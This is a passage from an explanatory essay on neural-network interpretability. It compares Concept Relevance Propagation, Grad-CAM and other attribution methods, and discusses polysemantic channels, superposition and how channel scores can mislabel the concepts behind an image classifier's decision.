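| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the people who saw Integrated Gradients learned almost nothing, yet they were the most confident. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, though the difference between it and Grad-CAM is within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the amount of information overwhelmed some people.

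Accuracy with ordinary LRP heatmaps was only 56.6%. CRP divides up the same kind of relevance, so its advantage must come from the several things it adds. People in the CRP group saw the four most relevant channels of a layer, each with a heatmap, example images and a written name. A captioning model proposed the names, and the researchers corrected them where they thought it necessary. The study is good evidence that this package helps people notice a border, but it doesn't show how much the names helped, or whether directions would have worked as well as channels if shown with the same pictures and names.

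### How Grad-CAM weights channels

Grad-CAM, the runner-up in the study, produces a single heatmap, but it too begins by giving each channel a weight. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer and compute how fast the class score y rises with each value in them. They then average these gradients over all Z positions and use the averages to add up the maps:

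α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij,  heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

Grad-CAM's last step removes regions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret α_k as the importance of feature map k, and they chose the last convolutional layer because they expect it to detect meaningful things such as object parts. In some networks, the class score is a weighted sum of channel averages. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes the older method for these networks, class activation mapping, which uses the network's own weights in place of α_k. Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap for these networks. In other networks, the averaging loses information. If a channel raises the score at one position and lowers it equally at another, its weight is zero and it drops out of the heatmap.

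Grad-CAM's heatmap does not depend on the channel basis, although its individual weights α_k do. Before the final ReLU, the heatmap's value at each position is the dot product of the averaged gradient and the activation vector. If the activations are rotated and the next layer undoes the rotation, the gradient rotates too and the dot product stays the same. So Grad-CAM depends on channels only when someone reads a large α_k as evidence that channel k's concept mattered. CRP depends on channels more heavily because it names and scores each one. Under the z⁺ rule, even its pixel heatmap would change under such a rotation, because the rule discards negative contributions channel by channel.

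### One concept per channel, "for simplicity"

CRP can go from "channel 10 contributed this much" to "the red spot contributed this much" only if each channel stands for one concept. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues assume this "for simplicity", but say in the same paper that it will not hold in general. A channel can serve more than one purpose. For example, several classes use one filter to recognise watermark lettering, while another class uses it for a puma's whiskers. The researchers also write that concepts are generally encoded by sets of filters, either because several filters encode the same thing or because their directions together span a subspace that defines the concept.

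CRP can handle redundant channels by including all of them in the mask and adding up their relevance. It has more trouble with directions, because the mask either keeps a whole channel or drops it. In the toy layer, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) had a strength of 1.8 on the grass patch. A step of one unit along it raises the dog score by 2, so its attribution there is 1.8·2 = 3.6. A mask that keeps channels 1 and 2 gives 2·3 + 1·0 = 6 instead, because it also counts the part of those channels that does not lie along the direction.

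One might try to find the sets by grouping channels that are active together. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues did this in a late layer of VGG-16, comparing the channels' activation maps on each other's most relevant images. One cluster responded to buttons, keys and similar small tiles. Judging by the example images, channels 7 and 94 responded to round buttons, channel 357 to computer keyboard keys, and channel 446 to both.

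All four filters were active on pictures of remote controls and laptops, in partly similar places, but their relevance was very different. For "remote control", the two round-button filters counted in favour and the keyboard filter counted against. For "laptop", the signs were nearly the opposite. Filter 446 had little or no relevance for either class, but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four into one "button" concept would have shortened the explanation but hidden the difference that helped the network tell the two classes apart.

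This is a good argument against grouping channels by activation alone, but a weaker one for treating the single channel as the right unit, because the relevance scores also fit another description. If a network separates round from rectangular buttons by weighing some filters against others, the concept that decides between the classes could be a direction, with positive weights on filters 7 and 94 and a negative weight on filter 357.

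### Later versions for transformers and directions

Fraunhofer HHI, where CRP was developed, describes later uses of the method in object detection and segmentation on its page *Concept Relevance Propagation*. In these uses, CRP revealed concepts that lay in the background instead of on the object. Transformers needed new rules because an attention block multiplies two sets of computed values, while the basic LRP rule covers only an activation times a fixed weight. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks. They therefore gave no scores to the hidden coordinates in the feed-forward blocks, which are the better candidates for meaningful channels.

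Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out relevance rules for the whole transformer. When two computed values are multiplied, for instance, each receives half of the product's relevance. One backward pass then scores every hidden coordinate. They tested the method on a vision transformer by removing parts of the image, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and measuring the gap between the two confidence curves. A larger gap means a more faithful explanation. AttnLRP scored 6.19, against 0.80 for gradient × input and 2.60 for the best method based mainly on attention.

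Most of this gain came from the γ rule, which puts extra weight on positive contributions, rather than from the new attention rules. An older version of LRP scored 2.53 on its own and 6.06 once the researchers gave it the same γ rule they used for AttnLRP. The test also scores regions of the image, so it provides little evidence about hidden coordinates. The paper's examples of hidden coordinates come from a language model, Phi-1.5. One coordinate that was active on text about cold weather was highly relevant when the model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified another coordinate associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. In 2025, *Revisiting LRP* pointed out that the existing transformer versions ignore the model's encoding of position and therefore violate conservation, so the scores in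 a layer need not add up to the whole decision.

LRP can also start from a direction, which is a weighted combination of channels. *CRAFT* (2023) finds directions by factorising activations and draws a Grad-CAM heatmap for each. *VITAL* (2025), which generates images showing what a part of a network responds to, applies LRP to CRAFT's directions. It finds the position where an image's activation vector aligns most closely with the direction, then starts the backward pass there with the direction's weights as the initial relevance. For a single channel, the weights would be 1 on that channel and 0 on the others. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels matter to the direction, but not how much the direction contributed to a class score, because the relevance starts from the direction's weights and not from the class.

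## Why do many channels respond to several unrelated things?

CRP treats a channel's relevance as the relevance of one concept, so it gives a misleading name to any channel that responds to several. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It also describes a channel that detects little besides cars, and shows that the next layer spreads cars over several channels that mainly detect dogs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports a channel in a late layer of the same network that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. That study's copy of the network used batch normalisation, which the original lacked. Zhou and colleagues had found that batch normalisation reduced the number of nameable channels in AlexNet.

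A channel that seems to respond to unrelated things might be detecting a property they share that nobody has noticed. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that a cat-and-car channel is detecting sleekness. If so, images generated to activate the channel should include other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets. Researchers who tried this found only cats and cars. This is evidence against sleekness, but the channel could still be detecting a property that no one thought to look for. A comment on the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) gives the example of someone who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction would look polysemantic to them because its value rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix.

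### Mixed channels, spread concepts and superposition

Researchers often confuse three facts about a layer. A channel may be polysemantic, like the one that responds to both cats and cars. A concept may be spread across several channels. And a layer may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. According to the 2024 essay, researchers and funders often wrongly equate polysemanticity with superposition, although polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation for it.

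Suppose, for example, that two channels represent two concepts, with fur along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and wheels along (0.71, −0.71). Suppose also that we read the activations before the ReLU, where they can be negative.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum along the fur direction | Sum along the wheel direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur, strength 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| Wheel, strength 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 2 |

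In a layer with two channels, channel 1 can be equally active for fur and for wheels because the directions for these concepts are rotated away from the channel axes. Each concept is spread over both channels, but the two directions are at right angles, so the weighted sum for each concept picks up nothing of the other. This layer has no superposition as defined in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), which requires that concept directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover the strength of each concept within a stated error. The survey uses a similar rotated layer to show that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, while the overlap between concept directions does not. Overlap is unavoidable once concepts outnumber dimensions.

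Superposition implies polysemantic channels. If a layer has more concepts than channels, and each concept has a non-zero weight on at least one channel, then at least two concepts must share a channel. But polysemantic channels don't imply superposition, as Neel Nanda also notes in his glossary of the field, quoted in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

The distinction affects what could replace the channel as the unit of attribution. In the rotated layer, a different set of axes could give every concept its own axis without needing more axes than there are channels. With superposition, no rotation can do this, and a complete explanation needs more directions than the layer has channels.

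### Why sharing pays when concepts are rare

*Toy Models of Superposition* shows how superposition can arise, using tiny networks trained on invented data in which the concepts are known in advance. Each input x lists the strengths of n concepts. A concept's strength is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

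h = Wx,  x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents concept i. Training adjusts W and the constants b to reduce the error Σ I_i (x_i − x̂_i)², where I_i is the importance of concept i. Written out for one concept, the reconstruction is

x̂_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i).

The term with x_i is the concept itself. The sum is interference, meaning whatever leaks in from other concepts whose directions overlap with W_i.

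Without the ReLU, positive and negative leaks both add to the error. The best the network can do is store the m most important concepts at right angles and drop the rest. With the ReLU, if concept j is the only one present and its direction has a negative overlap with W_i, the sum for concept i is negative and the output is correctly 0. A negative constant b_i can also cancel a small positive leak, though it weakens the genuine signal too. Most of the remaining error arises when several concepts occur together.

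Sparsity matters because sparse concepts rarely occur together. With five independent concepts that are each present half the time, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs. If each is present a tenth of the time, this falls to 8%. A network trained to store five concepts in two dimensions kept only the two most important ones when the concepts were common. At 80% sparsity, it stored four in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

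Real layers have far more dimensions, which leaves more room for directions that barely overlap. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the largest overlap among d unit-length directions in m dimensions, √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). For 5,120 directions in a layer with 512 channels, that limit is only about 0.042. Small overlaps can still add up. If 20 other concepts are present at full strength and each contributes 0.042 with the same sign, the total is 0.84, nearly as much as the concept itself would produce.

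The toy model assumes that concepts are sparse, which is plausible for images because most positions in a photograph contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head. But the researchers deliberately built this sparsity and a surplus of concepts into the data, and they say it is very unclear how far the results extend to real networks.

### Two concepts in one dimension

The smallest case has two concepts, say a cat's face and the front of a car, and a single dimension with weights W = [1, −1]. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the corresponding concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The layer stores h = x₁ − x₂, and with b = 0 the reconstruction is (ReLU(h), ReLU(−h)).

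| In the image | Stored value h | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Cat only | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Car only | −1 | (0, 1) |
| Cat and car | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network recovers each concept perfectly when it occurs alone but loses both when they occur together (the last row). No decoder could recover them in that case, because the stored value is the same as for an image with neither concept.

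Shi and colleagues work out when the shared code has a lower error than storing only one concept. If each concept is present with probability p, independently of the other, the shared code makes two errors with probability p², for an expected squared error of 2p². Storing only the cat and always predicting "no car" has an expected error of p. With p = 0.05, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, and sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because the cat-only code could predict the car's average value instead of zero, which would cut its error to p(1 − p). Sharing then has the lower error only when p is below one third.

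Concepts that rarely occur together can share a channel with especially little interference. Cat faces and car fronts rarely occupy the same spot in a photograph, which could explain why one channel in InceptionV1 responds to both, but doesn't prove it.

The decoder's nonlinearity is essential here too. At p = 0.05, the ReLU decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance of each concept. The best linear decoder accounts for exactly half, however rare the concepts are, so a linear test could suggest that half of a concept is missing when the network can recover nearly all of it.

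### Single-concept and mixed channels in one network

The dimensions in this model differ from the channels of a convolutional layer because no nonlinearity acts on h to single out its axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore also tries a version with h = ReLU(Wx), which makes the hidden axes a privileged basis. This version has ten concepts and five channels. For each level of sparsity, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest error.

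| Chance that a concept is present | Best network found |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five channels with one concept each |
| About 20% to 50% | Three channels with one concept each, two channels sharing three concepts |
| 15% | Two channels with one concept each, three sharing five |
| 12% | One channel with one concept, four sharing six |
| About 5% to 8% | Five channels sharing eight concepts |
| 4% or less | Each concept represented by a pair of channels |

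The middle rows contain both clean and mixed channels. The most important concepts tend to have their own channels, while less important ones share channels. A network like InceptionV1 could therefore contain both carefully verified curve detectors and a channel that responds to both cats and cars. A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with individual channels, but having more concepts than channels makes this less likely.

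This version of the model can rebuild its input without a hidden ReLU, so it learns to bypass the ReLU wherever possible, for example by adding positive constants that keep every channel above zero. This is a serious weakness because an image classifier needs its hidden ReLUs, and its balance between clean and mixed channels may be different.

### Mixing without a shortage of dimensions

Channels can also become mixed when a model has enough dimensions to give each concept its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on small models with at least as many dimensions as concepts. The random weights at the start of training can by chance favour the same channel for several concepts. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activations, can then preserve this overlap.

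The 2024 essay adds that the pressure to align concepts with individual channels may be weak. Misaligned concepts do the most harm when they occur together, which sparse concepts rarely do, so noise in training or an explicit penalty on the weights could outweigh the benefit of aligning them. Sparsity therefore favours mixed channels even without a shortage of dimensions.

Some computations also need mixed quantities. A ReLU layer can approximate the product of two numbers through the identity

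xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

For x = 3 and y = 2 this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A layer that multiplies this way has channels that respond to x + y, and a researcher who varies x and y separately would find that they respond to both. The problem has only two inputs, so there is no superposition. The essay concedes the objection that x + y is the real concept here and that the channel therefore responds to only one thing. It also concedes that neither this cause nor weak alignment explains the most striking cases, in which the things a channel responds to are almost certainly unrelated. Its author suspects that superposition causes a substantial share of polysemanticity in practice, and has not demonstrated the alternatives in a real model.

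One way to test whether concepts share neurons because there are too few is to add more. Kong and colleagues (2026) split each neuron into several sparser ones while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. On artificial logic tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and raised accuracy, especially where neurons had represented many features. It also improved convolutional networks. These results fit the idea that concepts were competing for neurons. However, random splits worked nearly as well as planned ones, so the gain didn't depend on separating particular concepts.

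### If concepts overlap, so do their directions

Superposition also causes problems if we replace channels with directions. Black and colleagues argue that when concepts outnumber dimensions, some concepts' own directions must be polysemantic. In the pentagon, for example, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a concept at strength 1 also produces a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. If fur and wheels are neighbours, a reading of 0.31 along the fur direction could come from fur at strength 0.31 or wheels at strength 1.

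Subtracting a threshold of 0.31 before a ReLU removes the interference from a single neighbour and leaves 0.69 for fur at full strength. It also removes the response to faint fur, and two neighbours present together still produce 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. Black and colleagues think networks can tolerate superposition because of this kind of suppression. In their example, channel A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, while channel B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later channel that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) stays at zero when only one of them is active at strength 1, and detects a car wheel when both are. It would wrongly detect a car wheel if a cat's ear and a dumbbell appeared together.

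The meaning of a direction can also depend on the magnitude of the activations along it. When Black and colleagues multiplied a layer's activations for a picture of a cougar by a constant, which changes their magnitude but not their direction, the network's output changed to "cheetah".

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* proposes groups of neighbouring regions in activation space as the natural unit. Each ReLU divides the space into a half where it is on and a half where it is off, and together the ReLUs cut the space into regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the rest of the network is a single linear map plus a constant, so a direction has a consistent effect there. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in the state of only one ReLU, so they transform activations in similar ways. On this account, a direction is polysemantic when it overlaps with several groups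 of polytopes, each with its own meaning.

The evidence for this is mixed. When Black and colleagues clustered InceptionV1's activations, most clusters contained one kind of thing, but nearby activations tend to come from similar images whatever the right unit is. In a better test, pairs of images from different classes had more polytope boundaries between their activations, relative to the distance between them, than pairs from the same class. The difference was small, grew in deeper layers and was absent in an untrained network. When they scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed where boundaries were sparse, although they had expected it to change where boundaries were dense.

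Black and colleagues' results also give some support to using directions as the unit. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations as sums of a few non-negative parts, and found largely monosemantic directions in both InceptionV1 and a language model. So although overlap can in principle make some directions respond to several things, many may be specific enough to name. Black and colleagues were also unsure whether polytopes were worth the trouble, since the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

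### How common are mixed channels?

Measuring to what extent a layer's channels each respond to several unrelated things requires a definition of "unrelated" that a computer can apply. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes one and applies it to layer3 and layer4, the last two stages of ResNet-50.

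For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most, from a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They turned each patch into a vector with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and sorted the vectors into between two and five clusters, whichever number separated them best. Three scores then describe the result:

- S measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to patches in the same cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The channel's score is the average over patches.
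- Q measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the photographs.
- D measures how clearly each cluster can be named. It compares the cluster's average vector with 1,602 text prompts and takes the gap between the best match and the runner-up.

Gupta and Kumar compared each score with 20 scores from randomised data and converted the difference to a scale where 0.5 means chance and 1 means far above it. The polysemanticity index is the product of the three converted scores, so a channel at chance on all of them gets 0.5³ = 0.125.

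A real channel from layer4 scored higher on the index than a randomised one 98.7% of the time, and a real channel from layer3 did so 94.0% of the time. The median layer4 channel scored higher than three quarters of the layer3 channels. Channel 1680, which had a 54% to 46% split between column-like structures and foliage, scored high, while channel 1721, which responded consistently to dog faces, scored lower.

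They also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the most active patch of an image. Replacing it with a patch from the same cluster raised the channel's activation by an average of 0.15 of its usual range, while using a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it. This confirms that the clusters affect the channel differently. But both clusters come from the channel's 50 strongest patches, so it is odd that a channel supposedly responding to both favours one so clearly.

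These numbers don't measure what share of the channels are mixed. Scoring above randomised data shows that a channel's top patches have structure, but that would also be true of a channel that responds only to dogs. The formula for D doesn't require the clusters to have different names, so two groups of dog pictures could both score well. The scores in layer4 might therefore be higher because deeper channels respond to things that are easier to name and closer to the class labels, even if those channels are no more mixed.

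The calibration of S is doubtful as well. Gupta and Kumar say they created its randomised data by rotating the CLIP vectors. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so each channel's randomised scores should equal its real score, putting every channel at chance. But they report that S alone perfectly separated real from randomised channels in layer4, so their calculation must have differed from their description. The channel ranking was also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the original ranking, and replacing CLIP's text encoder gave a correlation of 0.21 between the old and new values of D.

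Like most studies of mixing, this one also looks only at the strongest activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), whose results the survey summarises, showed that these can be misleading in the language model BERT. People saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated BERT's own coordinates and in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets chosen at random. Asking people or models to name what activates a channel therefore can't settle how common mixing is. According to the 2024 essay, automatic descriptions explained more than half the variance for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, another language model. That suggests neurons that respond to a single concept are rare in GPT-2, but a bad description can also produce a low score, and image models may differ.

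### What the 2026 survey regards as established

Shi and colleagues accept that toy models show a real trade-off between storing more concepts and keeping them separate, and that mixed units form even when dimensions are plentiful. No one has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. They also list as an open question whether superposition describes trained networks or is only a useful way to think about them.

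Stevinson and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence from trained image models. They studied vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They compared the overlap between class directions with the effects of adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to alter the predicted class. The narrower the layer, the more closely the two matched, as one would expect if crowded directions interfere with each other. But the study examined the directions of whole classes at the network's output, so the result is little evidence about how the middle layers represent concepts such as fur or wheels.

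A direct test of superposition would count the concepts that a decoder can recover from a layer. Shi and colleagues define a layer's packing degree as the largest number of overlapping concepts that one decoder can recover within a fixed error, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 would demonstrate superposition for those concepts, but Shi and colleagues found no such measurement for any trained network. For vision, Broden partly provides a suitable list of concepts, since it has far more concepts than AlexNet's conv5 has channels. Fong and Vedaldi worked with both but did not count how many concepts a decoder can recover from the layer at once.

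## What does channel attribution get wrong when concepts share channels?

Nobody has counted how many concepts a trained layer holds, but a little algebra is enough to work out what sharing does to channel scores. Suppose that each concept k has a direction d_k, with weight d_ki on channel i, and that a picture contains the concept at strength s_k. The layer's activations are then

a = Σ_k s_k d_k.

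Suppose also that the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, w · a, as the toy dog score was. Writing out both sums gives

w · a = Σ_i Σ_k w_i s_k d_ki.

The terms of this sum form a table with a row for each channel and a column for each concept. Each cell is what one concept contributes to the score through one channel. Row i adds up to w_i a_i, which is gradient × input for channel i. Column k adds up to s_k (w · d_k), the contribution of concept k, which is what people want to know when they ask how much the fur mattered.

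The channel totals (rows) and the concept totals (columns) both add up to the class score, so completeness doesn't favour either. But the channel totals don't determine the concept totals, since moving an amount between two cells in the same row changes two column totals and no row total. Someone who knows the weights can divide the channel totals by them to recover the activations, but recovering the concepts from the activations also requires the concept directions, and even those may not be enough when concepts outnumber channels.

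The two sets of totals are sure to match only if each channel carries one concept and each concept uses one channel. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ask for the same two properties, which they call monosemanticity and non-redundancy. They write mainly about language models, and warn that an attribution over the wrong units can be faithful to the computation and still mean little to a person.

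### A cauliflower scored as a clock

An invented layer has two channels and represents three concepts as directions: clocks along (1, 0), cauliflowers along (0.8, 0.6) and wheels along (0, 1). A picture shows a cauliflower on a handcart, with the cauliflower at strength 2 and the wheel at strength 1, so the activations are 2·(0.8, 0.6) + 1·(0, 1) = (1.6, 2.2). The class "wall clock" has weights w = (1, −1).

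| | Clock | Cauliflower | Wheel | Channel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0 | +1.6 | 0 | +1.6 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1 | −2.2 |
| Concept score | 0 | +0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |

Suppose someone names each channel from the pictures that activate it most. If no concept exceeds strength 2, a clock can raise channel 1 to 2 while a cauliflower alone can raise it only to 1.6, so the channel's top pictures all contain clocks. With channel 1 named "clock", the explanation of the handcart picture is that a clock raised the score by 1.6, although the picture contains no clock. Channel 2, named "wheel" in the same way, receives −2.2, but the wheel accounts for only −1 of that.

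The wrong names are the most obvious error, but correcting them would leave others. The cauliflower raises the score by 1.6 through channel 1 and lowers it by 1.2 through channel 2, so its net effect is only 0.4. Someone who sees only the channel scores would think the result depended on two strong, opposing pieces of evidence.

Cancellation can also happen inside a channel. In the layer described earlier, where fur lies along (0.71, 0.71) and wheels lie along (0.71, −0.71), a picture with both at strength 2 has zero activation in channel 2, so that channel's score is zero whatever its weight. If the weight is 1, fur contributes +1.41 through this channel and the wheel contributes −1.41, but neither contribution appears in the explanation.

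A concept that uses many channels may also go unnoticed because no single score shows its total. If ten channels each contribute 0.5 because of one concept, the concept contributes 5, but all ten rank below a single channel with a score of 1. Adding the ten scores gives the concept's total if those channels carry nothing else. This fails in the handcart picture, where the cauliflower contributes +0.4 but the two channels that carry it add up to −0.6, because the sum includes the wheel's contribution.

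The last error arises when someone who distrusts the "clock" evidence sets channel 1 to zero. The score for "wall clock" then falls from −0.6 to −2.2. This drop of 1.6 exactly matches the attribution, so a removal test would confirm the channel's score even though its name is wrong. Zeroing the channel removes the larger part of the cauliflower. If the network also has a "cauliflower" class with weights (0.8, 0.6), that class's score drops from 2.6 to 1.32. The layers above now receive (0, 2.2), the same activations as a picture of only a wheel at strength 2.2.

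This limits what the removal experiments on real networks can show. When 20 channels of VGG-16 accounted for nearly all of its confidence, that was evidence that the researchers had picked the right channels, but not that they had labeled them with the right concepts.

### When the layers above are not linear

Gradient × input treats the class score as a weighted sum of a middle layer's activations, although in a real network it isn't one. This is partly justified for a ReLU network because, inside each polytope, the layers above compute a linear map plus a constant. The score is then f(a) = g · a + c, where g is the gradient. With g in place of w, the table is exact for f(a) − c. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) proves a split of this kind for one family of networks, with gradient × input for the inputs and one combined term for all the constants, which belongs to no channel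 or concept.

Reading a total as the effect of removing something is an approximation. Suppose the class score is ReLU(a₁ − a₂ + 0.8). For the handcart picture, the score is then 0.2, the gradient is still (1, −1), and the table does not change.

| What is missing | Change expected from the table | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | +1 | +1 |
| Cauliflower | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Channel 2 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
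| Channel 1 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

Removing the cauliflower or channel 1 pushes the sum below zero, where the ReLU is flat, so the score can't fall any further. This problem affects both channel scores and concept scores. With a smooth nonlinearity such as GELU, the linear description generally isn't exact in any region.

Real activations are rarely an exact sum of the concepts on any list, so the table needs an extra, unnamed column for the remainder. Relevance scores, such as those from Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), may differ from gradient × input. The table still works for them with R_i/a_i, the channel's relevance per unit of activation, in place of the weight w_i wherever the activation is not zero.

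### The same decision on other axes

Unlike concept scores, channel scores depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the activations and weights of the handcart example by 45 degrees, as in the earlier ReLU example, changes the activations to (−0.42, 2.69) and the weights to (1.41, 0).

| | First axis | Second axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | +1.6 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| After the rotation | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

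The two channels' conflict is gone, and one axis now accounts for the entire score. At other angles, the first axis can contribute anything from about −2.22 to +1.62, so the original channels happen to split the score almost as sharply as possible. The concept scores stay at 0, +0.4 and −1 at every angle, because each comes from a dot product, and rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product.

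*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a similar example with three hidden numbers. After a rotation, the network still computes the same function, but the coordinate that has no effect on the output is now a mixture of all three old ones. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) also uses a rotation. It inserts the rotation and then its inverse at a layer, which leaves the activations unchanged, and measures the contributions between the two.

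Sarpong and Commey's axioms for attribution methods include implementation invariance, which requires two models that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. This makes sense for pixels, which exist independently of the model. Channel scores cannot satisfy the axiom, because they differ between the original layer and the rotated one even though both compute the same function. I don't think this alone counts against channels, because a channel is part of the implementation and its score should depend on how the network is built.

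The ReLU singles out the channel axes, which is a reason to prefer them to axes at 45 degrees. But Brown and colleagues found that separate training runs don't produce the same channels, so two equally good networks could give a picture the same class score but different channel scores.

### Watermarks, whiskers and webs

Filter 361 in a late layer of VGG-16 shows how such a mistake could arise in a real network. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues found it while explaining the network's output for a photograph of a safe. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark, and filter 361 was among the layer's most relevant filters within that band. The pictures that activate it most strongly show thin white lines, including spider webs and whiskers, but the pictures in which it is most relevant mostly show lettering.

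They then switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the band, one after another. The watermark helped the network, but the network could still recognise the safe without these filters.

Other classes also use filter 361. In watermarked pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, the filter again responded to the lettering, which has nothing to do with the objects. But the network also uses it to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider web, which are valid evidence for those classes. A developer who named the filter "watermark" and deleted it would weaken the evidence for pumas and webs. The deletion might not remove the false clue either, since several other filters respond to the same lettering.

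Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues therefore suggest a correction for the affected classes only. They inferred the likely harm from the relevance scores but did not measure how far accuracy on pumas would fall.

Filter 361 could be described as responding to a single concept, thin white lines, since letters, whiskers and webs all consist of them. That description would fit every picture, but it would not reveal that the network was relying on a watermark. Filter 350, in a version of VGG-16 without batch normalisation, is harder to describe as one concept because it responds to both cars and coarse patterns. Of the ten classes that activate it most on average, eight are vehicles, such as ambulances and minibuses, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. By relevance, however, its top three classes are alligators, limousines and crocodiles.

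In one picture of an alligator, filter 350 ranked second in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In a picture of an ambulance, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%, even though the picture activated it very strongly. Anyone who named the filter "car" based on its strongest activations would have to report "car" as one of the main reasons the model recognised the alligator.

### Do mixed channels make Grad-CAM unreliable?

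Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*. They trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from human stem cells. Dyes marked the nuclei, the mitochondria (which supply energy) and the lysosomes (which break down waste). The network learned to tell healthy neurons from neurons with three kinds of mutation linked to Parkinson's disease, and a simple classifier on top of it reached 90.3% accuracy.

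Some of the network's channels were active on both mitochondria and lysosomes. The network averages each channel over the whole image before classifying the image, so a high average could come from either structure. Park and colleagues conclude that a high average cannot be attributed to a specific cause, and that this undermines methods like Grad-CAM.

The first conclusion is sound and restates the problem of rows and columns, but the second doesn't follow. Suppose the cauliflower and the wheel in the handcart picture are at different positions, and the class score is the weighted sum of the channel averages. Then, before its final ReLU, Grad-CAM's value at each position is proportional to the dot product of the weights and the activations there.

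| Position | Activations | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|
| Cauliflower | (1.6, 1.2) | +0.4 |
| Wheel | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Average | (0.8, 1.1) | −0.3 |

The class score is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, so the map divides it correctly between the two positions even though the channels are mixed. The values are the concept scores from the first table. Giving each concept its own channel would not change the map, as long as each concept kept the same effect on the score.

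The classifier that Park and colleagues used is close to this case. It scales the vector of channel averages to length 1, then takes a weighted sum with no constant term. The scaling causes a problem for Grad-CAM because doubling all the activations leaves the class score unchanged. If the gradients pass through the scaling step, the map's values therefore add up to zero before the final ReLU. This would happen even if each channel represented only one concept.

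Grad-CAM can also mislead when only one channel is involved. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* points out that averaging the gradients over positions can highlight places that did not raise the class score. Suppose a channel detects only wheels, with activations of 1 on the left and 2 on the right, and the layers above give these positions weights of 3 and −1. The true contributions are +3 and −2. Grad-CAM uses the average weight, 1, for both positions and reports 1 and 2, so it highlights the right side most, even though that side lowered the score.

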